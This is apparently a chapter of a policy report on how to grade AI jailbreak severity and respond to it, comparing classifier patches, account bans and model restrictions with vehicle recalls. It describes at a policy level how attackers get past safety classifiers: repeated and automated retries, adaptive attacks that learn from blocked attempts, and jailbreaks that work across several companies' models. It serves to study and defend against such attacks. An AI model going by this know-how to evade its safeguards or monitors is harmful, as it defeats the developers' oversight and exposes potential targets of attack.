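In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also proposed a scale. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, described it as a rating system in the style of CVSS, the standard scale for software flaws, that covers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These correspond to three of Anthropic's axes. Anthropic's drafting partners Amazon, Google and Microsoft also belong to the Forum, so the two proposals probably have a lot in common. The Forum's backing could matter more than any difference in the axes, because governments can compare reports about different companies' models if rival developers grade jailbreaks the same way.

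A grade is most useful if people know beforehand what response will follow from it. Anthropic presents CJS as a common language and does not prescribe a response for each level. CNAS goes further: it insists that higher risk should bring a stronger and faster response, and it suggests measures outside the model, such as helping likely targets strengthen their defences. But it does not say how severe a jailbreak must be to justify each response, so two officials could agree on the severity and still disagree about whether to withdraw the model.

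*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, does tie levels to safeguards, but it grades models instead of jailbreaks. Government agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, as the Department of Energy does with nuclear facilities. A model's hazard level would also help in grading jailbreaks, because it would record in advance how bad a complete failure of the model's safeguards could be.

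### Adding scores or multiplying them

Anthropic adds its scores, which may seem wrong because the factors that make up a risk usually multiply. For example, a jailbreak that is twice as harmful and that three times as many people can use is six times as bad.

The objection has a good answer if each step on an axis multiplies risk by the same factor. If that factor is ten, a score of 4 on one axis and 2 on another stands for 10⁴ × 10² = 10⁶, and adding the scores also gives 6. Adding levels on such a scale therefore multiplies the risks behind them, and Anthropic calls its scale logarithmic "in spirit". NHTSA's generic matrix has the same additive pattern. A score of 0 on this kind of scale stands for a small amount rather than nothing, so capability gain needs its own rule to stop the scoring.

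It is harder to decide whether a point on one axis should count as much as a point on another. Suppose a scale has four axes, each scored from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that is public, easy and very broad but helps attackers only slightly scores 1 for capability gain and 4 on each of the other axes, for a total of 13. Another jailbreak gives expert-level help with attacks, but only one trusted researcher knows it. It scores 4 for capability gain, 2 for breadth, 2 for ease and 0 for discoverability, for a total of 8. Adding the scores makes the weak public jailbreak seem far more serious than the one that could cause a disaster if it leaked.

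Multiplying these raw scores makes the comparison even worse. The weak jailbreak gets 64 and the dangerous one gets 0, because one of its scores is zero. Multiplication can still work if the factors are chosen carefully. MITRE's *CWSS v1.0*, a scale for software weaknesses, multiplies a base score by factors for how exposed the weakness is and how much it matters to the organisation. But underestimating any one factor then lowers the whole result.

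The latest version of CVSS instead bases its scores on a ranking by experts, who compared typical combinations of ratings and put them in order of severity. AI developers could do the same once they have graded a few dozen real jailbreaks.

Until then, it would be better to report two numbers than one total. Anthropic already groups its axes into what the attacker gets and how soon it could become a real problem. With separate scores, the weak public jailbreak would rate as urgent but limited, and the secret one as grave but leaving some time to act. The developer could use the first number to decide how strongly to respond and the second to decide how fast.

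### Lessons from CVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Log4Shell got a 10. According to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), the base ratings describe qualities of a flaw that stay the same over time and wherever the software runs. Threat ratings cover what changes over time, such as whether attackers are using the flaw, and environmental ratings cover conditions at a particular organisation. If nobody fills in the threat and environmental ratings, the system uses worst-case values for them.

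Many organisations have looked only at the base score, which leaves them with long lists of "critical" flaws that nobody is attacking. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, from the CVSS SIG, which maintains the scale, strongly recommends adding the other ratings. A jailbreak scale could go wrong in the same way if officials saw only "CJS-3" and not the scores behind it.

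Unlike a CVSS base score, which describes the flaw itself, a CJS level describes what a jailbreak adds to the tools available at the time. Log4Shell still has a CVSS base score of 10, but a jailbreak that finds it today is CJS-0. Developers should therefore publish the score for each axis with every level, so that someone can update capability gain or discoverability without regrading the whole jailbreak.

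CJS also lacks a proper equivalent of the environmental ratings. None of its axes measures how many people can use the model. The same jailbreak might work on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but far more people can use Fable 5. Discoverability does not cover this difference because it concerns only who can find the technique.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* considers two other systems from software security. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Analysts using Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) answer a series of questions to choose an action, such as monitoring the flaw or fixing it at once. Security teams use both alongside CVSS because a severity score doesn't measure how likely an attack is or specify what to do about the flaw.

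A version of EPSS for jailbreaks would be difficult to build now because most evidence of misuse is in developers' private logs. A version of SSVC would be much easier. An assessor could first judge whether the output gives attackers something new, then whether outsiders already have the technique and whether a narrow fix exists. The answers would determine which of the available responses to use. This would link severity to action, which both Anthropic and CNAS leave unspecified.

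### Developers grading their own products

A developer that grades jailbreaks of its own models has an incentive to grade them low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers listen when FAR.AI brings them a finding but dispute its severity. The developers also set their own timetable for fixes and do not promise to act on any particular report.

The rule that nobody may lower a CJS level doesn't prevent this, because it applies only after someone has chosen the scores. A developer that wants a low grade can give capability gain a 0. A developer can also give a 0 in good faith, since the score depends on which tools it compares and how hard its testers try.

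There are still good reasons for the developer to grade first. It has the logs, knows how the safeguards work, and can produce a provisional grade within hours. An outside body would need access and time, and a dangerous jailbreak should not go unpatched while the outside body deliberates.

CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and then judge its severity. This would remove the commercial conflict of interest. Some people would still object, because the government never published the assessment behind its order on Fable 5, and a secret government grade is as hard to check as a company's. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hope to launch their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. As rivals, they have some incentive to expose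 one another's weaknesses, but they share an interest in lenient rules.

The petition process for vehicles suggests a compromise. The developer would patch what it could and publish a provisional grade with its reasons, leaving out the technique. An outside body would then confirm or change the grade and explain why. For jailbreaks, that body would need to decide within days or weeks. NHTSA took four years to decide on GM's petitions, while the trucks stayed on the road with the same inflators.

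### Hazards outside cybersecurity

CJS covers only cyber attacks, and Anthropic excludes even some related crimes, such as fraud and cryptocurrency theft. The idea of capability gain would also apply to biological weapons, but much of the scoring would not.

Breadth is the clearest example. Under CJS, a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0. In biology, a single correct answer might supply the step that an attacker could not work out alone, so a narrow jailbreak could be among the worst. Graders would also find it harder to judge the output. A security researcher can run an exploit on an isolated computer to see whether it works, but following instructions for a pathogen to test them would be too dangerous. The grade would rest on the opinion of a few experts, who would have to keep much of their reasoning secret. An exploit also loses most of its value once everyone has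 installed the patch, but dangerous knowledge about a pathogen can remain useful to attackers for years.

Capability gain is a poor measure of seriousness when the harm lies in the output itself. If a model produces a fake sexual image of a real person, that person suffers even if other tools could have made the same image, so the availability of those tools should not reduce the grade to zero.

Separate scoring rules for each field would deal with most of this. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes that agencies with different expertise jointly set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control of AI systems. A level 3 in biology would then need to be comparable to a level 3 in cybersecurity. Graders could make the levels partly comparable by attaching a rough amount of harm to each, such as the number of people who might die or the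 cost of the damage, but these estimates would be very uncertain for events that have never happened.

### When other models leak too

Judging a jailbreak against what other models already provide could lower standards across the industry. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300. If the help an attacker can get by jailbreaking those two models counts as already available, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a better-protected model has a capability gain of 0. Its developer then has no reason to fix it, and the next developer can point to three vulnerable models instead of two.

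The comparison is sound for a decision about one model at one time. If attackers can get the same help cheaply elsewhere, taking Fable 5 offline would hurt its users and hardly slow the attackers. But when every developer reasons this way, none of them has to fix anything, even though together they could remove the danger.

Vehicle law treats a shared fault differently. Takata's inflators were in cars from many manufacturers, but none could excuse its own cars by pointing to the others, and NHTSA oversaw recalls across the industry. Comparisons with competitors' vehicles can still matter. In the X-cars case, they helped show that the skids were an ordinary risk of driving, but an inflator that throws metal at the driver is not an ordinary risk, however many cars contain one.

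The most direct remedy is to leave jailbroken models out of the baseline. Help would count as already available only if an attacker could get it from a tool or model without bypassing any safeguards. Anthropic's first defence of Fable 5 would pass this test, since Anthropic said that other public models had found the same flaws without a bypass. If several models shared a jailbreak, CNAS's proposal to test each jailbreak across the industry would reveal this, and all the developers could fix it at about the same time.

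Open-weight models are harder to deal with. Once a capable one is public, the help it provides is permanently available, so the baseline should include it. Releasing an open-weight model with weak safeguards can therefore lower the severity grade of later jailbreaks of hosted models, which is a reason to assess the danger of such a release before it happens.

Some shifts in the baseline are also harmless or even welcome. The Frontier Model Forum noted in February 2026 that a cyber capability considered advanced today may become an ordinary part of defence. If developers still treated it as dangerous then, they would block security staff from routine work. The Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question and suggested that companies might need to agree on a common practice.

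FAR.AI has proposed a separate minimum standard for safeguards, built entirely from defences that developers already use. A developer that fell below it would have to improve its safeguards even if every known jailbreak of its model were CJS-0. Relying on existing practice makes the standard hard to dismiss as impractical. But if developers weakened their defences, a later edition could lower the standard to match, so each new edition should keep at least the protections of the last unless someone shows that they no longer help.

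## Fixing the safeguards while the model stays available

The mildest response to a jailbreak is a partial mitigation, which often means changing a classifier. The developer can replace a classifier without retraining the model, and every user gets the new version at once. Checking whether the change has worked is harder, because a fix can stop the reported technique while a slightly different one still works.

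### From a report to a release

The developer starts by reproducing the reported exploit and finding out which safeguards failed. A successful jailbreak has got past every safeguard that should have stopped it, so several may need fixing.

Next, the developer should reproduce each attack "and its variants", as CNAS wants government testers to do. A variant might use different wording, another language or a longer conversation, or apply the technique to a different piece of software. The developer should keep some types of variant entirely out of the training data and use them only for testing. A classifier trained on fifty rewordings of a prompt will probably recognise ten more, so testing it on those wouldn't show whether it catches other types.

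The developer can then quickly make the classifier stricter, so that it blocks requests it previously scored as only slightly suspicious. This stops more attacks but also blocks more innocent requests. Retraining the classifier on better examples takes longer, but it can reduce both missed attacks and wrongly blocked requests.

The biology update of August 2026 shows what retraining involves. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the set of rules that separates allowed requests from blocked ones, and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research requests. Anthropic reported that biology fallbacks fell by 85% but did not publish how many harmful requests the old and new versions miss,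 so outsiders cannot tell whether the update made the model less safe.

A proper test measures both missed attacks and false alarms, and false alarms can far outnumber the attacks caught even when the classifier is very good. Suppose one coding request in 10,000 is an attack, and a classifier catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it catches 99 of the 100 attacks and also blocks about 10,000 harmless requests, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. A stricter version that caught the last attack but doubled the false-alarm rate would block another 10,000 harmless requests. That could be justified if the attack might cause an epidemic, but not if it would find a minor software flaw.

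Before releasing the new classifier, the developer can run it silently alongside the old one and compare what each would have blocked. After release, the developer should monitor the fallback rate and search its logs for the exploit technique, including logs from the days before the fix, when someone may already have used it.

### The July 2026 classifier

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier to block the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. When a request is blocked, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging than before, though Anthropic has not published how many more.

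The 99% figure is the share of attempts using one known technique that the classifier blocks. It does not cover other techniques or an attacker who adapts after each block. Anthropic has not published the number of trials or said whether they included variants of Amazon's prompts. It adds that when an attempt does get through, the model's answer may be too vague to help an attacker. If so, attackers would get useful information in less than 1% of attempts with this technique.

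The fallback to Opus 4.8 makes the benefit of the fix harder to judge. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 matched what Fable 5 did in the report, so the system may send someone who repeats Amazon's requests to a model that can do the same work. The fix matters if the technique would also have worked on harder flaws, which only Fable 5 can find, but nobody has published a test of that.

Anthropic considered the behaviour in the report routine defensive work, so by its own account it made coding worse for honest users to stop something it thought nearly harmless. Getting the model back online may have justified this, but that benefit is separate from preventing attacks.

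### One technique or the weakness behind it

CNAS distinguishes patching a jailbreak from a "systemic" correction of the safeguards. The Amazon report shows why the second is so much harder.

Anthropic lets Fable 5 fix simple or already identified vulnerabilities but tries to stop it from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. These activities overlap because, as Kahn pointed out, a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it.

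A narrow fix trains the classifier to recognise the kind of request Amazon's researchers made. A complete fix would stop Fable 5 from repairing any code that might contain a serious flaw, and few programmers would then want to use it. The extra false alarms in July suggest that Anthropic moved partway towards the complete fix. It might do better to have the classifier check each answer before the user sees it and intervene only when the answer exposes a flaw that weaker models would miss. The model could then repair ordinary bugs freely, but the classifier would have to estimate how hard a flaw is to find, which a small system may not be able to do.

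The variants the developer held back help show which kind of fix it has made. If the classifier stops the reported prompts but misses most of these variants, it has learned only the technique. If it stops most of both, the developer has probably fixed at least part of the weakness.

### Why a small failure rate can still be too high

An attacker who fails can usually try again. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that *k* of them all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

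1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

When *p* is small, the result depends almost entirely on *p* times *k*. Making each attempt ten times less likely to work therefore gives about the same protection as allowing a tenth as many attempts.

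Account bans reduce *k*. Suppose the developer detects each failed attempt with probability *d* and immediately closes the account. The attacker's chance of succeeding before losing the account is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*). With *p* = 1% and *d* = 10%, that is about 9%, and the average account lasts about nine attempts. If the developer detects half of the failures, the attacker's chance falls to 2%. But an attacker with ten accounts has about a 62% chance at the 10% detection rate. Bans are much more effective if new accounts are expensive or hard to get.

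False flags add up by the same formula, which limits how quickly a developer can ban people. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless coding requests, a programmer who sends 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one flag. A developer that closed accounts after a single flag would soon ban many honest programmers. If it waited for three flags, about 8% of these users would still lose their accounts, and the share would be higher among security staff, whose ordinary work looks suspicious more often. Someone therefore has to review the flags before banning anyone, which gives an attacker time for more attempts.

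Monitoring after the fact reduces *k* in the same way, but only if the developer acts on the findings before the attacker has finished. Monitoring can also lead the developer to a second fix, which lowers *p* for everybody.

### When attempts are not independent

Real attempts depend on one another, so the formula can overstate or understate the risk. Sending the same prompt again often adds little, because a classifier tends to judge the same text the same way. Suppose nine prompts in ten never work and the tenth works 10% of the time. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who picks one prompt at random and repeats it 100 times has only about a 10% chance of success, because nine times out of ten they will have picked a prompt that never works.

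An attacker who learns from failure does better than the formula predicts. According to CNAS, the Anthropic defence that held out in January 2026 had faced 198,000 attempts. In February UK AISI developed a stronger method that improves an attack using only the model's outward responses, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The two results involve different systems, so they do not measure a decline in defences, but they do show that a large number of failed attempts may reveal little about whether the next method will work. Anthropic tells users when the classifier has blocked them, which is fair to honest customers but also lets attackers see which attempts failed.

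Many cyber attacks also require the attacker to succeed at several steps. If an attack has five steps and safeguards block 99% of attempts at each, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at each step has only about a 10% chance of completing all five. This helps explain why Anthropic worries less about techniques that work on only one or two steps.

On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak that needs many retries scores lower for ease of weaponization. This makes sense when each retry takes a person's time or risks the loss of an account, but a program can make the retries with little effort. A grader should therefore check whether an attacker could automate them before lowering the score.

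### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Carmakers can now repair some defects much as Anthropic repaired Fable 5, by sending new software to every car over the internet. An over-the-air update still counts as a recall if it fixes a safety-related defect, and NHTSA can open a recall query afterward.

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that follows traffic with automatic steering, and the driver is supposed to stay attentive. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports that investigators had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role. After two months of meetings with the agency, Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023. Electrek (2024) reported that Tesla did not accept NHTSA's findings but agreed to add more warnings.

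The recall made five changes, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists:

- Drivers could choose to start Autopilot with one pull of the control instead of two. With this setting on, a driver who accidentally overrode the steering would switch off the whole system, rather than leave the cruise control running.
- Away from highways, Autopilot demanded more attention from drivers who were approaching traffic controls.
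- It monitored drivers more closely just after they switched it on.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week.
- On the Model 3 and Model Y, attention warnings became larger and moved higher on the screen.

The one-week suspension works much like a temporary account ban. The recall as a whole had a similar aim to a jailbreak fix, since the cars worked as designed and the problem was how people used them.

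On 25 April 2024, just over four months after the recall, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate. It had counted 20 crashes of cars that already had the new software. In nine, the car hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. Six involved a loss of control on a slippery surface, and five followed an accidental steering override. These were the same three types of crash that had led to the recall.

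That count shows that the remedy did not prevent every crash of these types, but not whether it prevented some. NHTSA also needed to know how far people had driven with Autopilot before and after the update, so it asked Tesla for weekly mileage and the number of warnings for cars with and without the remedy. It also asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes each of the first changes would avoid, and whether it had tested them on people.

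In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA's engineers could not find any difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The single-pull setting was off by default in cars that received the update, and a driver could change it while driving. Letting drivers decline the remedy was a strange choice, because the defect was that they could too easily misuse the system.

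Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* that the letter showed the recall had done little to solve Autopilot's problems. That claim is stronger than the tests support, since they were preliminary and covered one condition. But NHTSA clearly had reason to doubt the repair.

The public still does not know whether the recall worked. Tesla sent its first answers on 1 July 2024 and asked NHTSA to keep all of them confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). In August NHTSA (2024) gave Tesla another week to answer one question. The agency appears to have published no conclusion in the more than two and a half years since it opened the query.

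NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) counts 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8%, as remedied by the end of 2025. A car counts as remedied once it has the update, so the figure doesn't measure the update's effect on crashes.

### Two more software recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, is an even closer parallel to an AI developer with a hosted model, because it owns its vehicles and can update all of them itself. Its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. When Waymo filed a recall on 10 December 2025, it stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that every affected vehicle already had the new software.

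The violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, is examining school bus incidents in Austin, Texas, on 12 and 14 January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. In *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, St-Pierre (2026) reports 19 violations from schools in Austin and six from schools in Atlanta.

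Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March. A later change may have solved the problem, or violations may have continued without the police issuing citations. NHTSA will have to find out what caused the later incidents, but installing the update on every vehicle did not end them.

The repair of a power-steering fault in 2023 Teslas went better. Excess voltage could damage a circuit board and make the car hard to steer. Tesla began sending out a software fix in October 2023 and filed a recall in February 2025. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V092* (2026) shows that 375,713 of the 376,241 recalled cars had the fix by spring 2026. NHTSA closed its investigation that June because complaints had clearly fallen after the update, according to *美国监管部门关闭针对特斯拉Model 3及Model Y转向失控调查* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Jiemian (界面新闻). The agency will keep monitoring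 the repair.

In this case NHTSA could measure the outcome, and nobody was trying to defeat the fix. The number of jailbreak reports is a worse measure. It may fall after a patch because the patch works, because researchers have moved on to a newer model, or because people who still have a working technique are keeping it quiet.

### Testing whether a fix holds

Evidence that a developer has installed a fix does not show that it works, so the fix needs its own test. For a jailbreak, testers should first repeat the reported technique. Skilled people who did not build the fix should then choose new variants to test and spend a fixed number of hours trying to adapt the attack. They should run the same tests on the old safeguards to measure how much the fix achieved.

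The testers also need a large sample of ordinary requests from the people most likely to trigger false alarms. For the July classifier, these would be programmers repairing their own code. A developer could publish both error rates and the amount of testing without revealing the technique.

Testers must also be able to reach the model. Refusals and fallbacks hampered outside evaluators even before the suspension, and a classifier that blocks more harmless requests makes this worse. Developers could give approved testers accounts that show which model and which safeguard handled each request.

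The developer should also keep the reported prompts and their variants, and rerun the test with them on every later version of the safeguard. NHTSA noticed that Tesla had changed the sensitivity of one of its new attention checks after the Autopilot recall, and asked why. AI developers also have understandable reasons to adjust a safeguard after fixing it. Anthropic said it would keep refining the July classifier to reduce false alarms, and each refinement could let the old technique through again.

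### When patching first makes sense

Patching a model without taking it offline lets people who aren't exploiting it keep using it. It also lets the developer learn from real requests, including harmless ones that a new classifier wrongly blocks. Repeated fixes can succeed. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported that NHTSA closed its investigation of the feature in April 2026 after a series of updates. None of the incidents had involved a major crash, and the agency thought them too rare and too mild to justify further action. Imperfect patches are much easier to accept when each failure does little damage.

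Fable 5 is weaker evidence for patching first than it may seem, because the model was offline for the roughly two weeks Anthropic spent on the fix, so nobody had to accept the risk of leaving it exposed. A developer whose model is still running may need something faster. It could block a much wider range of requests on the first day, then narrow the block as it retrains the classifier. Anthropic's broad biology block at launch worked similarly, and the company says waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

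The case against patching is that it may never end. An attacker who knows a technique used to work has a good starting point for finding the next one. If the developer responds to each new variant by blocking a little more, honest users have more of their requests blocked each time. The biology update shows that a developer can later reduce false alarms, but doing so took several weeks, and attackers may need only hours to find another variant.

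A developer should therefore decide in advance what would show that patching has failed. One sign would be independent testers restoring the dangerous output within a day of each fix. Another would be false alarms that make the model useless for the work the patch was supposed to protect.

Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. In June it was setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Its example of a jailbreak this severe is one that attackers are already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. Most developers would want to act well before that. Because Anthropic promises only to begin deploying mitigations, it is also unclear how long users will stay exposed.

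If a good fix will take weeks and the danger is too great to wait, the developer can limit the dangerous function in the meantime. Waymo did this in 2026 when it learned that its cars might enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed. According to NHTSA, the company restricted freeway driving while it developed new software.

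## Finding what is affected and restricting only that

Waymo could keep its cars off freeways because it knew where the danger was and controlled every car. A developer that wants to restrict a model in the same way has to know which versions, users and functions a jailbreak affects, and be able to separate them from the rest. Carmakers have long had to work out which vehicles share a defect, and they have sometimes got it badly wrong.

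### How a carmaker decides which cars to recall

A recall rarely covers every car a company has sold. Under Part 573, the manufacturer must identify the affected vehicles by make, model, model year and dates of manufacture, and name the supplier if another company made the part. It must also explain how the affected vehicles differ from similar vehicles left out of the recall. If a factory fitted a bad batch of bolts for three weeks, the recall may cover only the cars it built in those weeks. Owners can check whether a recall includes their car by entering its unique vehicle identification number on NHTSA's website.

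This works well if the manufacturer knows what went wrong and which cars have the part. In the recalls of Takata air bag inflators, nobody fully understood the cause for years, and the list of affected cars kept growing.

### Takata's inflators

The propellant in these inflators, a form of ammonium nitrate, could degrade enough to make the inflator burst in a crash. NHTSA began by investigating six ruptures. At the end of 2014, some of the recalls still applied only in very humid regions.

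By November 2015 the recalls covered about 23 million inflators and 12 vehicle manufacturers. A year later they covered about 61 million inflators and 19 manufacturers, according to NHTSA's *Third Amendment to the Coordinated Remedy Order With Annex A* (2016). The recalls grew partly because of tests on inflator types that had seemed safe. When Takata tested 961 used inflators of one driver-side type, three burst.

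On 22 December 2015 an airbag inflator burst in a 2006 Ford Ranger in South Carolina and killed the driver. Ford had already recalled the truck, but only for the passenger-side inflator. The driver's inflator was a type that had never burst in testing, which had included 1,900 firings of parts from the most humid region. Even if all 1,900 had been of this type, the lack of ruptures would have ruled out only rupture rates above about one in 630. South Carolina was also outside the humid region as NHTSA then defined it.

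Early in 2016 three research organisations briefed NHTSA on the cause of the ruptures, and the agency concluded that most resulted from a combination of age, repeated changes in temperature, and moisture. Stephen Ridella of NHTSA had said in *Coordinated Remedy Program Proceeding* that an inflator in an eight- or nine-year-old car that had always been in Miami was more likely to rupture than one in a three-year-old car. NHTSA added California and South Carolina to the high-risk region and divided the rest of the country into two zones, with the lowest short-term risk in the north.

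The explanation also made the recall much larger. Any of these inflators without a drying agent would eventually become dangerous, so in May 2016 Takata agreed to a schedule for recalling all the frontal ones by the end of 2019. From then on, climate and age mainly determined how soon a car would be repaired, because Takata could not make enough replacements for everyone at once.

NHTSA put the vehicles into 12 priority groups. Carmakers had to have enough parts for the first group by 31 March 2016 and for the last by 30 September 2020. The last two groups were cars already fitted with a new Takata inflator of the same design, which was safe when new but would also degrade. Several groups depended on whether a car had ever been registered in the most humid zone, because moving a car north does not undo the damage. By 1 December 2016, the inflators had burst in 220 incidents in the United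 States, killing 11 people and injuring at least 184.

The Ford Ranger case shows the danger of limiting a recall before anyone understands the cause of the defect. Similarly, a developer that has seen a jailbreak work on only one version of a model should not assume that the others are safe. Partial restrictions on AI also carry a risk that regional recalls did not. Repairing cars in Florida did not make inflators in Minnesota more likely to burst, but an attacker who loses access to a model through one route can try another.

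Priority groups are more useful for restoring access after a restriction, when the developer has to check customers one by one, than for patching, when it can give every user a new classifier at once. In June 2026, the US government similarly let organisations that defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again before anyone else.

### Which parts of an AI service to check

A model has no production date stamped on it, but most of the questions in a vehicle recall have an equivalent.

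| Vehicle | AI model | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Model year | Version | Whether the technique works on earlier and later releases |
| Shared part | Shared base model | Which other products use the same underlying model |
| Optional equipment | Safeguard configuration | Whether some customers have looser or different safeguards |
| Place of registration | Access route | Whether it works through the app, the programming interface and cloud resellers |
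| Owner | User group | Whether free, paying and vetted users can all do it |
| Conditions of use | Task and tools | Whether the model can only answer, or can also run code and act |

The base model and the safeguards need separate checks. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share one model, but a technique that only bypasses Fable 5's classifiers matters little for a Mythos 5 customer whose account does not have them. A technique that bypasses the shared model's refusal training might affect both.

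The risk can also differ by access route. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a guide to its scheme for approved security customers, explains that Amazon's Bedrock cloud service does not yet support human review of automated safety flags. The same jailbreak could therefore be riskier on Bedrock than on Anthropic's own platform, because there may be nobody reviewing the flags that would reveal it.

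The guide lists four current models, three levels of approved access and ten ways of reaching Claude. Not every route offers every level, but there are still up to 100 combinations before counting tools. Testers can reduce the work by grouping configurations that should behave alike and testing a few from each group. Similarly, when Takata had to preserve used inflators as evidence, it sorted them into 439 groups by carmaker, inflator type, part prefix and year of manufacture, and proposed keeping a set number from each, according to NHTSA.

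### Jailbreaks that work on several companies' models

Some jailbreaks affect products from many developers, much as Takata's inflators affected cars from many manufacturers. The CERT Coordination Center, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, describes two in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). One worked on services from eight companies, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and the other worked on seven of the same services. Each jailbreak worked with almost identical wording across services, which the centre took as a sign of "a systemic weakness within many popular AI systems".

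The centre rated both jailbreaks as low in severity on their own but thought their reach increased the risk. If one developer had restricted its model, attackers could have used another developer's. Developers may still have needed different responses, because the same technique is more dangerous on a more capable model.

Carmakers could look up which cars had a Takata inflator, but nobody has identified a common component behind these jailbreaks. The developers may have trained their models in similar ways or on similar text. Until someone finds the cause, each developer has to test its own products.

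The authorities also had much more power over the carmakers than the CERT Coordination Center had over AI developers. Whenever Takata filed a new defect report, each affected carmaker had to file its own within five business days. The centre could only notify developers and ask for a response. It contacted most of them on 6 March 2025 and published on 25 April. Of the seven companies in its table of responses, only DeepSeek had sent a statement, calling the problem a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in its architecture. The centre wrote that various companies had changed their services to stop the jailbreaks, but its table does not show which ones.

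A rule like the one for carmakers would help. A developer that confirmed a serious jailbreak would tell other developers in confidence, and each would have a few days to report whether its own models were affected.

### Five kinds of deployment correction

Once developers know what is affected, they can restrict it in several ways. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides these into five categories. The report covers only hosted models.

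| Correction | Examples | Hazard it suits | Use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Blocking abusers, or admitting only approved users | Misuse by people the developer can identify, or work too risky to offer to strangers | Vetted access at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Access frequency limits | Caps on prompts, automated calls or numbers of users | Harm that grows with volume, such as mass disinformation | Limits on approved users in Anthropic's higher tiers |
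| Capability or feature limits | Output filters, shorter memory, less autonomy | Dangerous content that a filter can recognise, such as pathogen designs | Fable 5's classifiers |
| Use-case limits | Bans on high-stakes uses, narrower versions, fewer tools | Failures in one setting, or a powerful model that users need for only one task | Mythos 5 inside a code-scanning product |
| Shutdown | Removing the model from the market | Danger that no narrower measure would contain | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 |

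Limiting how often a user can query the model helps against someone who wants to scan thousands of computers for flaws, but does little against someone who needs only one correct answer about a pathogen.

O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that raises its hourly limit on prompts. Users then build agents that can work for long periods, and some use them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except emergency services and other safety-critical customers, whom it had listed in advance. Without such a list, the company would have to choose these customers during the emergency or restrict them along with everyone else.

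A restriction should not depend on the safeguard that has just failed. If a jailbreak gets past the classifier that recognises security work, setting that classifier to block all such work may not stop the attacker. Limiting access to approved accounts would still work, because the account check doesn't depend on what the user writes. Removing the model's ability to run code would also work, if the system enforces this outside the model.

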